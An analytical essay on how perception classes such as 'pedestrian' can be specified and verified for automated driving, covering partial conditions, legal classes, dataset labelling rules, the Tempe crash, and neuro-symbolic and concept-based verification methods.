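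"Obstacle" is at least as loose a term as "pedestrian", since we might disagree about whether a plastic bag, a puddle or a cloud of steam is one. Spanfelner and colleagues mention drink cans and gully covers that radar may misclassify as cars. Salay and Czarnecki can still call obstacle detection specifiable, because sensors such as lidar, which measures distances with a laser, detect fairly directly whether something is in the way. Engineers can then treat anything above a certain size as an obstacle.

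| Class | Can we define it in terms of objects? | Is there a short condition on the sensor data? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in the United States | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian | Nearly, if we may use "person" | No |
| Obstacle | Only loosely | Roughly, with lidar |
| Accident, for an airbag | Only loosely | Yes, but it is sometimes wrong |

In these four cases, engineers can specify the software when there is a short condition on the sensor data, whether or not the class has a good definition. Salay and Czarnecki are therefore probably right that nobody can completely specify a classifier that finds pedestrians in images. But this conclusion does not depend on their premise that human categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, since it also holds for stop signs, which are well defined.

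If a new law settled every doubtful case of "pedestrian", engineers would know exactly which results to count as failures, but they would be no closer to a condition on pixels that identifies pedestrians. They could program Czarnecki and Salay's definition almost at once if a sensor reliably reported whether each object was a person, where it was and what it was riding, though they would still disagree about scooters and wheelchairs.

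Marko and colleagues mention two changes on real streets that show the same difference. When people began to wear face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic, developers had reason to retrain their perception software, although nobody doubted that a masked pedestrian was a pedestrian. Electric scooters gave developers reason to retrain it too, but they also raised a question about the definition, because someone had to decide whether the people standing on them were riders.

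For "pedestrian", most of the difficulty comes from identifying objects from pixels. The rest comes mainly from borderline cases, which can exist even when all members of a class share a feature. Family resemblance matters more for a class as broad as "vehicle". Even with a sensor that recognised every car, sled, horse and elevator, engineers would still have to decide which of them to count as vehicles.

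## Partial conditions and stipulated definitions

Salay and Czarnecki doubted that anyone could completely specify a pedestrian classifier. They proposed changing ISO 26262 so that developers of a learned component must specify requirements for its data and write the strongest partial specification of its behaviour they can find. A developer who needs an answer for every case can instead stipulate a definition, as legislators do when they decide who counts as a pedestrian and as companies do when they write instructions for image labellers.

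### Upper and lower bounds

A partial specification can bound a class from two sides. Things that meet a sufficient condition are in the class, things that fail a necessary condition are out, and the specification leaves the rest open. Let S be the set of things that meet the sufficient condition, P the set of pedestrians, and N the set of things that meet the necessary condition. Then

S ⊆ P ⊆ N

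where ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. S is a lower bound on the class and N is an upper bound.

In Salay and Czarnecki's pair of conditions, S contains everything with a complete human body in a standing posture, and N contains everything less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. We can try the pair on four examples, if we count walking as a standing posture and suppose that the person on stilts reaches 8 feet 8 inches:

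| | Standing body? | Under 8 feet? | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking adult | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | No | Yes | Open |
| Shop mannequin | Yes | Yes | Pedestrian |
| Person on stilts | Yes | No | Both "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" |

The partial conditions classify the walking adult correctly. They leave the wheelchair user undecided, which isn't a mistake, because a trained classifier can still decide that case. They misclassify the mannequin, a known exception that meets the sufficient condition without belonging to the class.

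A person on stilts meets the sufficient condition by having a standing body but fails the necessary condition by being too tall, so no classifier can satisfy both conditions. Even a partial specification has to permit some output, and here it permits none. Adding "under 8 feet tall" to the sufficient condition would remove the conflict but exclude the person on stilts. Measuring the body without the stilts would give the right answer, but the software would have to tell a leg from a stilt.

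Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the conditions hold with high likelihood, so the conditions cannot support a proof about every object. The proportion of exceptions also varies by place. If one standing body in 10,000 across a city is a mannequin, the proportion will be much higher outside a row of clothes shops.

The conditions also leave many cases open. A dog, a litter bin and a plastic bag are all under 8 feet tall and none has a standing human body, so a classifier may label each of them either way. There are 2ⁿ ways to classify n open cases, or 1,024 for ten cases. Salay and Czarnecki suggest further conditions that would narrow the choice, such as an outline that every pedestrian must fit or a maximum distance from the road.

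They also suggest that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, because a figure there may be a mannequin. This condition puts the mannequin outside N, but it still has a standing body and so remains in S. Anyone who adds a necessary condition has to check it against the sufficient ones.

### Never missing a pedestrian

A requirement never to miss a pedestrian calls for the upper bound. If the vehicle treats everything in N as a pedestrian, it will miss none, provided the necessary condition has no exceptions, but it will raise a false alarm for everything in N that is not a pedestrian. A vehicle that reacted only to things in S would raise few false alarms, but it would miss every wheelchair user.

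A vehicle that applied the 8-foot rule to every object would brake for litter bins and pigeons. Salay and Czarnecki accept that the rule cannot be used this way, and propose it as a fall-back for when a trained detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence. The vehicle then assumes that the object is a pedestrian unless it is at least 8 feet tall, and plans for unpredictable movement. The rule adds little here beyond excluding some tall objects. It also does not catch confident mistakes, since a detector that classifies a crouching child as a litter bin with high confidence will never trigger the fall-back.

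Obstacle detection provides a more useful upper bound, because every pedestrian in the road is an obstacle. Salay and Czarnecki suggest running a conventionally programmed obstacle detector alongside the trained classifier and relying only on the detector for safety. The vehicle can then avoid pedestrians without recognising them as such. But Salay and Czarnecki point out that this is not enough if the vehicle cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and has to know which one is a person.

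Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, accepted false alarms of a different kind. Their vehicle has to stop if a pedestrian is using the crossing. At 60 km/h it needs about 50 metres to stop comfortably, so the decision to brake has to be made before it is clear what the pedestrian will do. They therefore counted any pedestrian within a metre of the crossing as intending to cross, and expected some unnecessary stops.

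They mentioned a further requirement not to stop unnecessarily but left it out of their example. Without it, a vehicle that stopped at every crossing, with or without pedestrians, would meet the braking requirement. They did close a similar loophole in their rules for labelling images. Each box must contain the whole pedestrian and be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that does. Without the size limit, labellers could draw enormous boxes, and a detector trained on them would report empty road as occupied.

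### Invariances

An invariance is a change to the input that should not change the output. If g is a function that alters an image, such as by adding snow, a classifier F is invariant under g if

F(g(I)) = F(I)

for every image I. This doesn't settle whether the answer should be yes or no, but it can extend an answer from a settled case to an open one. Suppose an image of a woman on a clear pavement meets the sufficient condition. If g adds snow up to her knees, her lower legs disappear and she may no longer meet it, but the invariance still requires a yes.

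Invariances also reduce the number of ways to label the open cases. If they divide n open images into k groups that must each receive a single label, there are only 2ᵏ ways to label the images instead of 2ⁿ. But invariances are not enough on their own, because a classifier that always outputs "no" satisfies all of them.

They can also be too strong. One example from Salay and Czarnecki is that moving the content of an image one pixel to the right must not change the classifier's answer. If each move drops the last column of pixels and fills the first with black, an image 1,920 pixels wide is completely black after 1,920 moves. The classifier must therefore give every image the same answer as the black one, so the only classifiers that satisfy the invariance are those that always output yes or always output no.

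We can avoid this by applying the invariance only while everyone in the picture stays inside the frame. Snow needs a similar limit, since enough of it would cover the woman. These limits refer to people and how much of them is visible, so developers cannot state them in terms of pixels alone. Invariances are still useful in practice. For example, developers can add artificial snow to already labelled pictures and use the results for training and testing.

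### Classes derived from traffic law

Wittgenstein allowed that anyone may draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose, and traffic law contains many such boundaries. In *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, Mori, Brown and Peters (2023) used the German road traffic regulations to work out which classes an automated car needs. They listed everything the regulations require a car to do and the objects mentioned in each duty. For instance, to let pedestrians cross at a pedestrian crossing, the car must recognise pedestrians, crossings and the carriageway.

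Under one stipulated definition, two kinds of object belong to the same legal class if exactly the same duties apply to both. Trees and walls can therefore share a class although they look nothing alike. Road users and wild animals need separate classes, because the car may have to give way to a road user but not to a deer. The classes form a tree, in which a narrower class inherits all the duties of the class above it and adds some of its own.

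Mori and colleagues then added classes for objects that differ in how badly a collision would hurt someone or how erratically they move. Finally, they divided the classes into kinds that people can easily recognise and label. They report 49 legal and safety classes and 100 perceptual ones, but the counts they give for each step add up to 45 and 80.

They found limited agreement between these classes and those of existing driving datasets. Among the object detection datasets, nuScenes had the most classes, with 23. Mapillary Vistas, in which labellers assign a class to every part of an image, had 66. The numbers alone are weak evidence that the datasets neglect the law, because about half of the legal classes are places and other things that a car does not collide with. Labellers cannot draw a box around a motorway, for example, as they can around a bus. But the method does justify each legal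 distinction by a difference in how the car has to behave.

It also shows that a car cannot always choose a safe default when it is unsure of a class. If only one narrower class adds duties to a broader one, the car can follow the narrower class's rules when in doubt. Mori and colleagues found four such cases but rejected two, because mistaking a motorway for a built-up area, or the reverse, would lead the car to drive at a dangerous speed. For most of their legal classes, either a false positive or a false negative leads the car to break a rule.

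For "pedestrian", the method's main weakness is that it leaves out attributes that change over time and relations between objects. Whether someone is a pedestrian depends on such a relation, since the same woman may be riding a bicycle one minute and pushing it the next. Labels can record such relations, and ASAM, which publishes standards for the car industry, gives the one between a pedestrian and a bicycle as an example. Mori and colleagues left for later work both relations and the question of whether another country's law would produce the same classes.

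Under German law, a car must treat the child on the kick scooter as a pedestrian. The regulations list kick scooters, push wheelchairs, prams, sledges and roller skates as things that are not vehicles, and apply the rules for pedestrians to the people who use them. Electric scooters come under separate rules and count as vehicles. But the list of things that are not vehicles ends with "similar" means of transport without a motor, so a court may have to decide whether a new device is similar enough.

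### Labelling rules in driving datasets

People who label images need answers that the law may not provide, such as how to treat a mannequin. The annotation company Scale reports that it chose the classes and wrote the labelling instructions for nuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. Researchers had used nuScenes as a benchmark for years before *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) described parts of its creation that no academic work had documented.

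The other two datasets in this comparison are the Waymo Open Dataset, from the self-driving company, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes mostly from German cities. Their labelling instructions lead to different answers:

| | Person pushing a bicycle | Person riding a kick scooter | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Pedestrian | Personal mobility | Pedestrian |
| Waymo | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | No label |
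| Cityscapes | Person | Rider | Not a person, since the rule covers only humans |

All three classify someone pushing a bicycle as a person on foot. They disagree about the scooter rider partly because they have different classes available. py123d's *Waymo Open Dataset* lists five labels for Waymo's boxes: unknown, vehicle, pedestrian, sign and cyclist. A scooter rider has to fit into one of these. Waymo's more detailed list of 23 classes for labelling parts of a scene includes pedestrian, bicyclist and bicycle, but has no class for scooters or wheelchairs.

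The Cityscapes instructions give the most explicit test. Labellers imagine the human moving one metre and stopping, and they label the human a person if they would walk and a rider if they would use a device. A wheelchair user is therefore labelled a rider, like the child on the kick scooter, although German law applies the rules for pedestrians to both. A developer who used the "person" class of a network trained on these labels to decide when the pedestrian rules apply would get both cases wrong.

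The test also needs judgement. A labeller cannot tell from a single picture of a man beside a bicycle whether he is about to walk or ride. The instructions count him as a person if both his legs are on the same side of the bicycle, but the labeller cannot apply this rule if, for example, a parked car hides the man's legs.

Reporting a mannequin as a pedestrian is correct in nuScenes but a false alarm in Waymo's dataset. A vehicle that cannot tell a realistic mannequin from a person should brake for both, and the nuScenes rule trains it to do so. Waymo's rule is closer to what the word "pedestrian" means, but it requires a network to distinguish things that may look identical.

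nuScenes also has two boundaries for "pedestrian". Its full list of classes places wheelchairs, pushchairs and personal mobility devices under the heading of pedestrians. Its detection benchmark counts only adults, children, construction workers and police officers, and ignores the rest. A network therefore loses nothing in the benchmark if it misses every wheelchair user.

These cases are also rare in the data. *data card nuScenes*, a third-party summary, gives 208,240 boxes for adults, 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for personal mobility. The number of different people is smaller, because the same person appears in many frames. Leaving out rare classes is sensible in a benchmark that compares networks, since their scores would be unreliable, but rarity is a bad criterion for deciding whom a vehicle has to brake for.

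Scale uses yet another definition of a pedestrian in the general-purpose labels it offers customers. It includes people who are sitting as well as those who are standing, but Scale labels only what is outside vehicles and buildings. Someone having lunch on a café terrace is therefore a pedestrian. Labellers can apply this rule easily because they only have to see where the person is.

### Limits on scope

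Developers can also leave "person" undefined and stipulate when the system has to find one. *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, suggests limiting a detector to pedestrians who are between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, between 3 and 50 metres away and less than 50% hidden. A child 2 metres from the car is still a pedestrian, but this detector does not have to find her, so another part of the system must.

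These limits need interpreting too. If "tall" refers to a person's height when standing, a man lying in the road is within the limits. If it refers to how far he rises above the ground, he is probably under 50 centimetres and outside them. If the detector misses him, a test engineer has to choose an interpretation before deciding whether it failed.

ISO/PAS 8800, the recent standard for AI in road vehicles, includes a development process that does not require a complete definition at the start. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, applies this process to a factory robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. The paper gives "what defines a human?" as an example of a question without an exact formal answer. It uses the training data and a description of the system's operating conditions in place of a formal definition.

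In their description, the entry for people gives speeds of up to 1.6 metres per second for walking and up to 2 metres per second for moving arms and legs. These figures come from existing standards, which also supply body measurements. A trolley could move at the same speed, so the figures cannot define a person, but they are useful for calculating how early the robot has to stop. During development, the team adds conditions that turn out to matter and collects more pictures of the cases that the system gets wrong.

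The requirement limits how often the detector may miss people. On 2,520 test frames with 7,532 labelled people, the detector missed 1,897, or about 25%. The frames included deliberately hard cases, such as people partly hidden or completely covered. Kurzidem and colleagues calculated that the chance of missing someone in nine frames in a row would be 0.2518⁹, or about 0.000004, which is below their limit of 0.00001.

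They warn that this works only if the misses are independent, which seems unlikely. They list unusual poses among the detector's weaknesses, and a worker who bends down to tie a shoe looks much the same in all nine frames. The units also differ, since the limit is for dangerous failures per hour but the calculation gives the probability for one group of nine frames. At ten frames per second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If someone were in view the whole time, we would expect about 0.016 failures per hour even with independent misses, which is more than a thousand times the limit.

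As a backup, Kurzidem and colleagues added a conventional program that detects movement. It can find a worker in an unusual pose, but movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a person. A worker may stand still, so the backup does not guarantee that the system finds everyone. It also adds false alarms, because the factory's transport vehicles move and the robot arm does not have to stop for them.

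### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vehicle's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

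The software used the class to predict where she would go. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The Board identified the probable cause as the safety driver looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

A better definition of "pedestrian" would probably not have helped, because the software failed to apply a class whose boundary was not in doubt. All three datasets in the comparison group a person pushing a bicycle with people on foot, as does Czarnecki and Salay's definition from the year of the crash.

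Uber's design included a harmful stipulation about how pedestrians behave. It made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, as Herzberg did. Gauerhof and colleagues also assumed that people would cross only at the crossing, to keep their example simple. In a vehicle on a public road, this assumption means that the software may mispredict a pedestrian's path even when it classifies the pedestrian correctly. Uber's software could have kept Herzberg's earlier positions and estimated her path from them without classifying her.

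## Examples, human judgement and trained networks as the standard

A specification writer who cannot state a condition for a class can instead point to something that already separates its members from everything else, such as a set of labelled pictures, human judgement or another trained network. Suppose a detector labels a wheelchair user as a litter bin. A developer can call this a mistake without defining "pedestrian" if the test set has a different label for the picture, if people would have recognised the person, or if a reference network did. These standards can disagree, so a proof that a detector meets one may not show that it meets another.

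### Labelled examples

A set of labelled pictures determines the classes of those pictures. It is consistent with any labelling of other pictures, so we can infer nothing about a new one until we add a measure of similarity. The choice of measure can change the answer. Suppose the labelled examples are a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall moving at 1.5 metres per second and a cyclist 1.2 metres tall moving at 3 metres per second. A new road user is 1.2 metres tall and moves at 2 metres per second. If we add the differences in height and speed, the new road user is 1.1 from the pedestrian and 1.0 from the cyclist, so the cyclist is nearer. If we measure speed in kilometres per hour instead, the distances become 2.4 and 3.6, so the pedestrian is nearer.

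An exemplar model has an explicit measure of similarity, but a neural network learns one in training that nobody has written down. This helps to explain why Salay and Czarnecki denied that a training set can replace a specification. They added that training is not verification either, because its purpose is to make the network fit the examples.

Pictures kept out of training support only a statistical claim about new ones. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that source is below 0.1%. But if one picture in 10,000 shows a wheelchair user, the classifier could get all of those wrong and stay below this limit. The claim also assumes that the labels are right.

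ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, gives reason to doubt that assumption. Its validation set has 50,000 photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. Its creators searched the internet for pictures of each class and asked people whether the class was present. People therefore considered one label at a time, and a label can seem reasonable when the alternatives aren't visible. For example, a feather boa received the label "quill" and a school bus the label "passenger car".

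Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the validation set by showing people several candidate labels at once, taken from the original labels and the predictions of six networks. They kept the original label where all six networks agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures to check. Five people judged each candidate, answering "yes" or "no" if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. Beyer and colleagues combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each person makes mistakes. This gave them 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and they discarded the other 3,163 pictures because no label was left. About 29% of the relabelled pictures had more than one correct label, either because they showed several objects or because ImageNet has duplicate classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

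The best recent networks predicted the new labels better than the original labels did. Some of the networks' success on the original labels, however, came from learning how people had compiled them, apparently including which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. More than 75% of the pictures with a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so several labels are correct. A network that chose among the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time.

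The new labels also depend partly on the networks. If every network had learned the same mistake from ImageNet, Beyer and colleagues would have kept the wrong label without showing the picture to anyone.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) later trained seven people to relabel the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A classifier that matched the original labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on about one picture in eight. The team also found that 33.3% of the pictures needed more than one label and that 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Beyer and colleagues had left 6.3% without a label, though they may have discarded some pictures only because people were unsure.

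Volkov and colleagues still had to define their classes even though they were labelling examples. They expected to write reliable guidelines before the labelling began, but had to keep revising them. The labellers asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. At first the labellers had to label every visible object, but the results depended on how hard each person looked for objects a few dozen pixels wide. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight.

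The choice of labels also affected how classifiers compared. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on labelled images and by 5–6% for general-purpose models that handle both text and images. Developers can record how many people gave each answer, as CIFAR-10H does, instead of choosing a single label, but they still have to decide when the vehicle should brake.

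### Changes that people tolerate

Human judgement can also set the limits of an invariance, such as how much snow a picture may contain before the classifier's answer is allowed to change. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that a classifier should tolerate a change as long as people do. They wrote this as two requirements, which in simplified notation are

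accuracy(f, Δ ≤ t) ≥ accuracy(f, originals)

agreement(f, Δ ≤ t′) ≥ agreement(f, Δ ≤ ε)

Here f is the classifier and Δ is the amount of visible change to a picture, from 0 to 1. The thresholds t and t′ mark where the change begins to affect people. The first requirement is that f be at least as accurate on altered pictures within the limit as on the originals. The second is that f give an altered picture the same answer as its original at least as often as it does when the change is tiny (at most ε). Developers can check the second requirement without knowing the right answers.

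A classifier can meet the requirement to keep its accuracy without meeting the requirement to keep its answers, because it may correct some old mistakes and make as many new ones. When Hu and colleagues tested seven networks on compressed pictures, one ranked second for keeping its accuracy and last for keeping its answers.

They measure visible change rather than a quantity such as added brightness, because the same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a pale one. Δ is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the picture. Otherwise it is 1 minus a standard score for how much visual information the altered picture keeps.

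To find the thresholds, Hu and colleagues showed pictures online to about 2,000 people, each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked whether it contained a car. They tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur and noise, and used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each kind. Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Hu and colleagues then grouped the pairs by Δ and looked for the point at which people's performance dropped significantly.

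For frost on ImageNet pictures, accuracy dropped at 0.84 and agreement at 0.91. On the smaller, blurrier pictures of CIFAR-10, both thresholds for frost were 0.61. A developer therefore cannot take a threshold from one kind of picture and apply it to another. Hu and colleagues also limited viewing to a fifth of a second to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver often has longer to look and might recognise a car through thicker frost.

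None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test was extremely strict. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, correctly classified 99.53% of the original pictures and 99.08% of those with added noise. To pass the accuracy test, a network's average accuracy on altered pictures had to exceed its average on the originals by 1.645 standard deviations of the difference. For ResNet50, one standard deviation was 0.61 percentage points. If that stayed the same, the network would have needed more than 100% accuracy on the noisy pictures.

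The size of the drop in accuracy is more informative. It was at most about half a percentage point for the networks trained on ImageNet, but as much as 8 points for one trained on CIFAR-10.

A classifier can meet both requirements and still be bad. One that labels a wheelchair user as a litter bin in clear weather can meet them by doing the same in frost. One that always answers "no car" also meets them, as long as the original and altered pictures contain the same proportion of cars. Developers therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on the original pictures, which again requires labels. Knowing how much frost people can see through also does not settle how to classify borderline cases such as the child on the kick scooter.

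### A trained network in the formula

Testing a classifier on samples cannot show that it will behave correctly on every possible image. A proof could, but it needs a condition on images, and nobody has a usable one for stop signs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, suggested training a second network to recognise stop signs and putting it in the formula. If f is the network that controls the vehicle and g is the reference network, the requirement is

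{I₁ = I₂} y₁ ← f(I₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(I₂) {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first pair of braces gives the input condition, that both networks receive the same image. The middle part stores their outputs as y₁ and y₂, and the last pair of braces gives the output condition. The whole formula is equivalent to ∀I (g(I) = yes → f(I) = decelerate).

Each artificial neuron in these networks outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or 0 if that sum is negative. We can therefore write both networks as a long list of equations and "if" conditions. A program called a constraint solver then searches for a counterexample, which is an image for which g outputs "yes" and f does not decelerate. If the solver proves that there is none, the requirement holds for every possible image.

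The word "stop sign" has dropped out of the formula, so what f has to do depends only on g:

| Is there a stop sign? | Answer of g | What f must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Decelerate |
| Yes | No | Anything |
| No | Yes | Decelerate |
| No | No | Anything |

If the reference network g misses a stop sign half covered with snow, the vehicle may drive past it without violating the requirement. If g mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, the vehicle must slow down for it. A controller that recognised the advertisement correctly and kept going would fail verification because its classification was more accurate than g's.

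We can still learn something about real stop signs by combining the proof with a test. The proof shows that f decelerates for every image on which g outputs "yes", so f can miss a stop sign only where g misses it too. If tests on labelled pictures show that g misses 2% of stop signs in a certain kind of traffic, f misses at most 2% of them there.

That could save a lot of work if many controllers used the same reference network. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks. They also advise training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, to avoid shared errors.

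In their experiments, they used small networks to classify handwritten digits and ten kinds of German traffic sign. They tried to prove three properties:

- If g recognises a class, f gives the same answer.
- If a picture resembles the training data, f classifies it with high confidence.
- Two networks give nearly the same output.

For the second property, Xie and colleagues used a network trained to reproduce typical pictures as g, and they treated a picture as unusual if g reproduced it badly. A network can thus also stand in for the vague condition "resembles the training data". The counterexamples they show with this condition looked like digits, whereas those found without it were often random noise.

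The 2,200 verification tasks covered all combinations of settings, with five repetitions. The solver proved only the first property, and only for traffic signs, where it succeeded in all 50 tasks. For digits, it found counterexamples to the first property in all but one task, which timed out. The other two properties failed for both digits and signs.

Xie and colleagues attribute the successful proofs to the low resolution of the traffic signs, which they had shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. But the proofs may have succeeded because g never outputs "yes", which would make the requirement true of any f. They do not report how accurately their reference networks recognised the signs. It would be surprising if two separately trained networks agreed in this way on every possible image, including noise, so they should have checked that g sometimes outputs "yes".

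A reference can also be a region in a space of encoded images. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from the requirement that a controller turn right whenever the image indicates a right turn. It encodes each image as a shorter list of numbers and replaces "indicates a right turn" with a region in the space of those lists. A proof then covers everything in the region, but someone still has to show that the images in it are the ones that indicate a right turn.

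### Concepts from a vision-language model

Training a reference network for each class would be laborious. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures with captions, can supply many predicates at once. CLIP, one such model, turns both pictures and captions into lists of numbers. Its training makes the list for a picture point in nearly the same direction as the list for its caption. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, used CLIP to write requirements for a separate image classifier, such as

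predict(x, truck) → wheels > ears

If the classifier labels picture x a truck, the concept "wheels" must be stronger in x than the concept "ears". They measure the strength of "wheels" as

strength(wheels, x) = cos(M·e(x) + d, w)

Here e(x) is the classifier's internal list of 512 numbers for the picture, and M and d translate it into CLIP's numbers. The list w is the average of CLIP's lists for several captions that mention wheels. The cosine is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

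The predicate is exact, but it describes wheels only indirectly, through the directions of lists. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to this interpretation, which they tested on labelled pictures. For trucks, the comparisons they expected usually held, except those involving writing on the vehicle.

They also define a predicate for having a concept at all, which is true if the concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. Taken literally, this means nothing can both have wheels and be metallic, because each concept would have to be stronger than the other. Mangal and colleagues avoid the contradiction by comparing a concept only with those irrelevant to the picture, but knowing which concepts are irrelevant requires knowing what the picture shows.

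Another weakness of the formula for strength is that e(x) comes from the classifier under test. In one example, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane from the picture itself, but it also labelled it a ship when given the classifier's translated numbers. A predicate based on those numbers can therefore repeat the classifier's mistake instead of exposing it. The proof covers only the last step, from the internal numbers to the label, and cannot show that the numbers describe the picture correctly.

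The proof also does not cover every picture. Mangal and colleagues found the lowest and highest values of each of the 512 numbers among pictures that the classifier labelled as trucks, and they checked all combinations within those limits. A photograph of an unusual truck may fall outside the limits, and some of the combinations they checked may not correspond to any photograph.

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later used the same predicates to look for mistakes instead of proving that there were none. Comparing 18 concepts with one another gives a table of 324 results for each picture. They checked whether a new picture's table looked more like those of correctly or incorrectly classified pictures. This check was about 80% accurate at detecting misclassified pictures, and about as accurate for pictures altered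 to fool the classifier. The predicates need only be useful evidence of mistakes here, so an occasional error about wheels does less harm than it would in a proof.

Other recent systems use a model's output to decide whether a predicate is true, then reason from the result. In *Think-Verify-Revise* (2026), a vision-language model writes a logical rule and a separate image network supplies the values of its predicates. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) checks reports that a model writes about medical images. A program translates the reported findings into predicates and uses clinical rules to check whether the diagnosis follows from them. This can guarantee that a report is consistent, but if the model reports fluid around a lung when the image shows none, a diagnosis can still follow logically from that false finding.

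### Consistency of a detector's own labels

Some requirements need no outside standard because they concern only whether a system's outputs are consistent with each other. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) gives the example that a classifier that predicts black wings must not also predict white wings or a pigeon.

Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL) and Spatio-Temporal Quality Logic (STQL) are languages for stating requirements of this kind about a detector's output over a whole video. In these logics, an object counts as a pedestrian in a given frame if the detector has labelled it as one. A typical requirement, in simplified notation, is

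∀t ∀o ((Label(o, t) = pedestrian ∧ Confidence(o, t) > 0.7) → Label(o, t + 1) = pedestrian)

TQTL can express requirements about labels, confidence and time. For example, if the detector labels object o a pedestrian in frame t with a confidence above 0.7, it must give o the same label in the next frame. STQL adds the position and size of the detector's boxes, so a writer could also require the boxes in successive frames to overlap.

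A vehicle can check such requirements while driving, since nobody has to label the pictures first. A similar rule for all classes would have detected the changing labels for Elaine Herzberg before the Tempe crash, without the system having to identify her as a pedestrian.

A detector meets a consistency requirement even if it labels a wheelchair user as a litter bin in every frame or never detects anything, but the braking proof needs a definition of a pedestrian that allows the detector to miss one. An inconsistency can also be correct, because the label should change when a cyclist gets off and starts pushing the bicycle.
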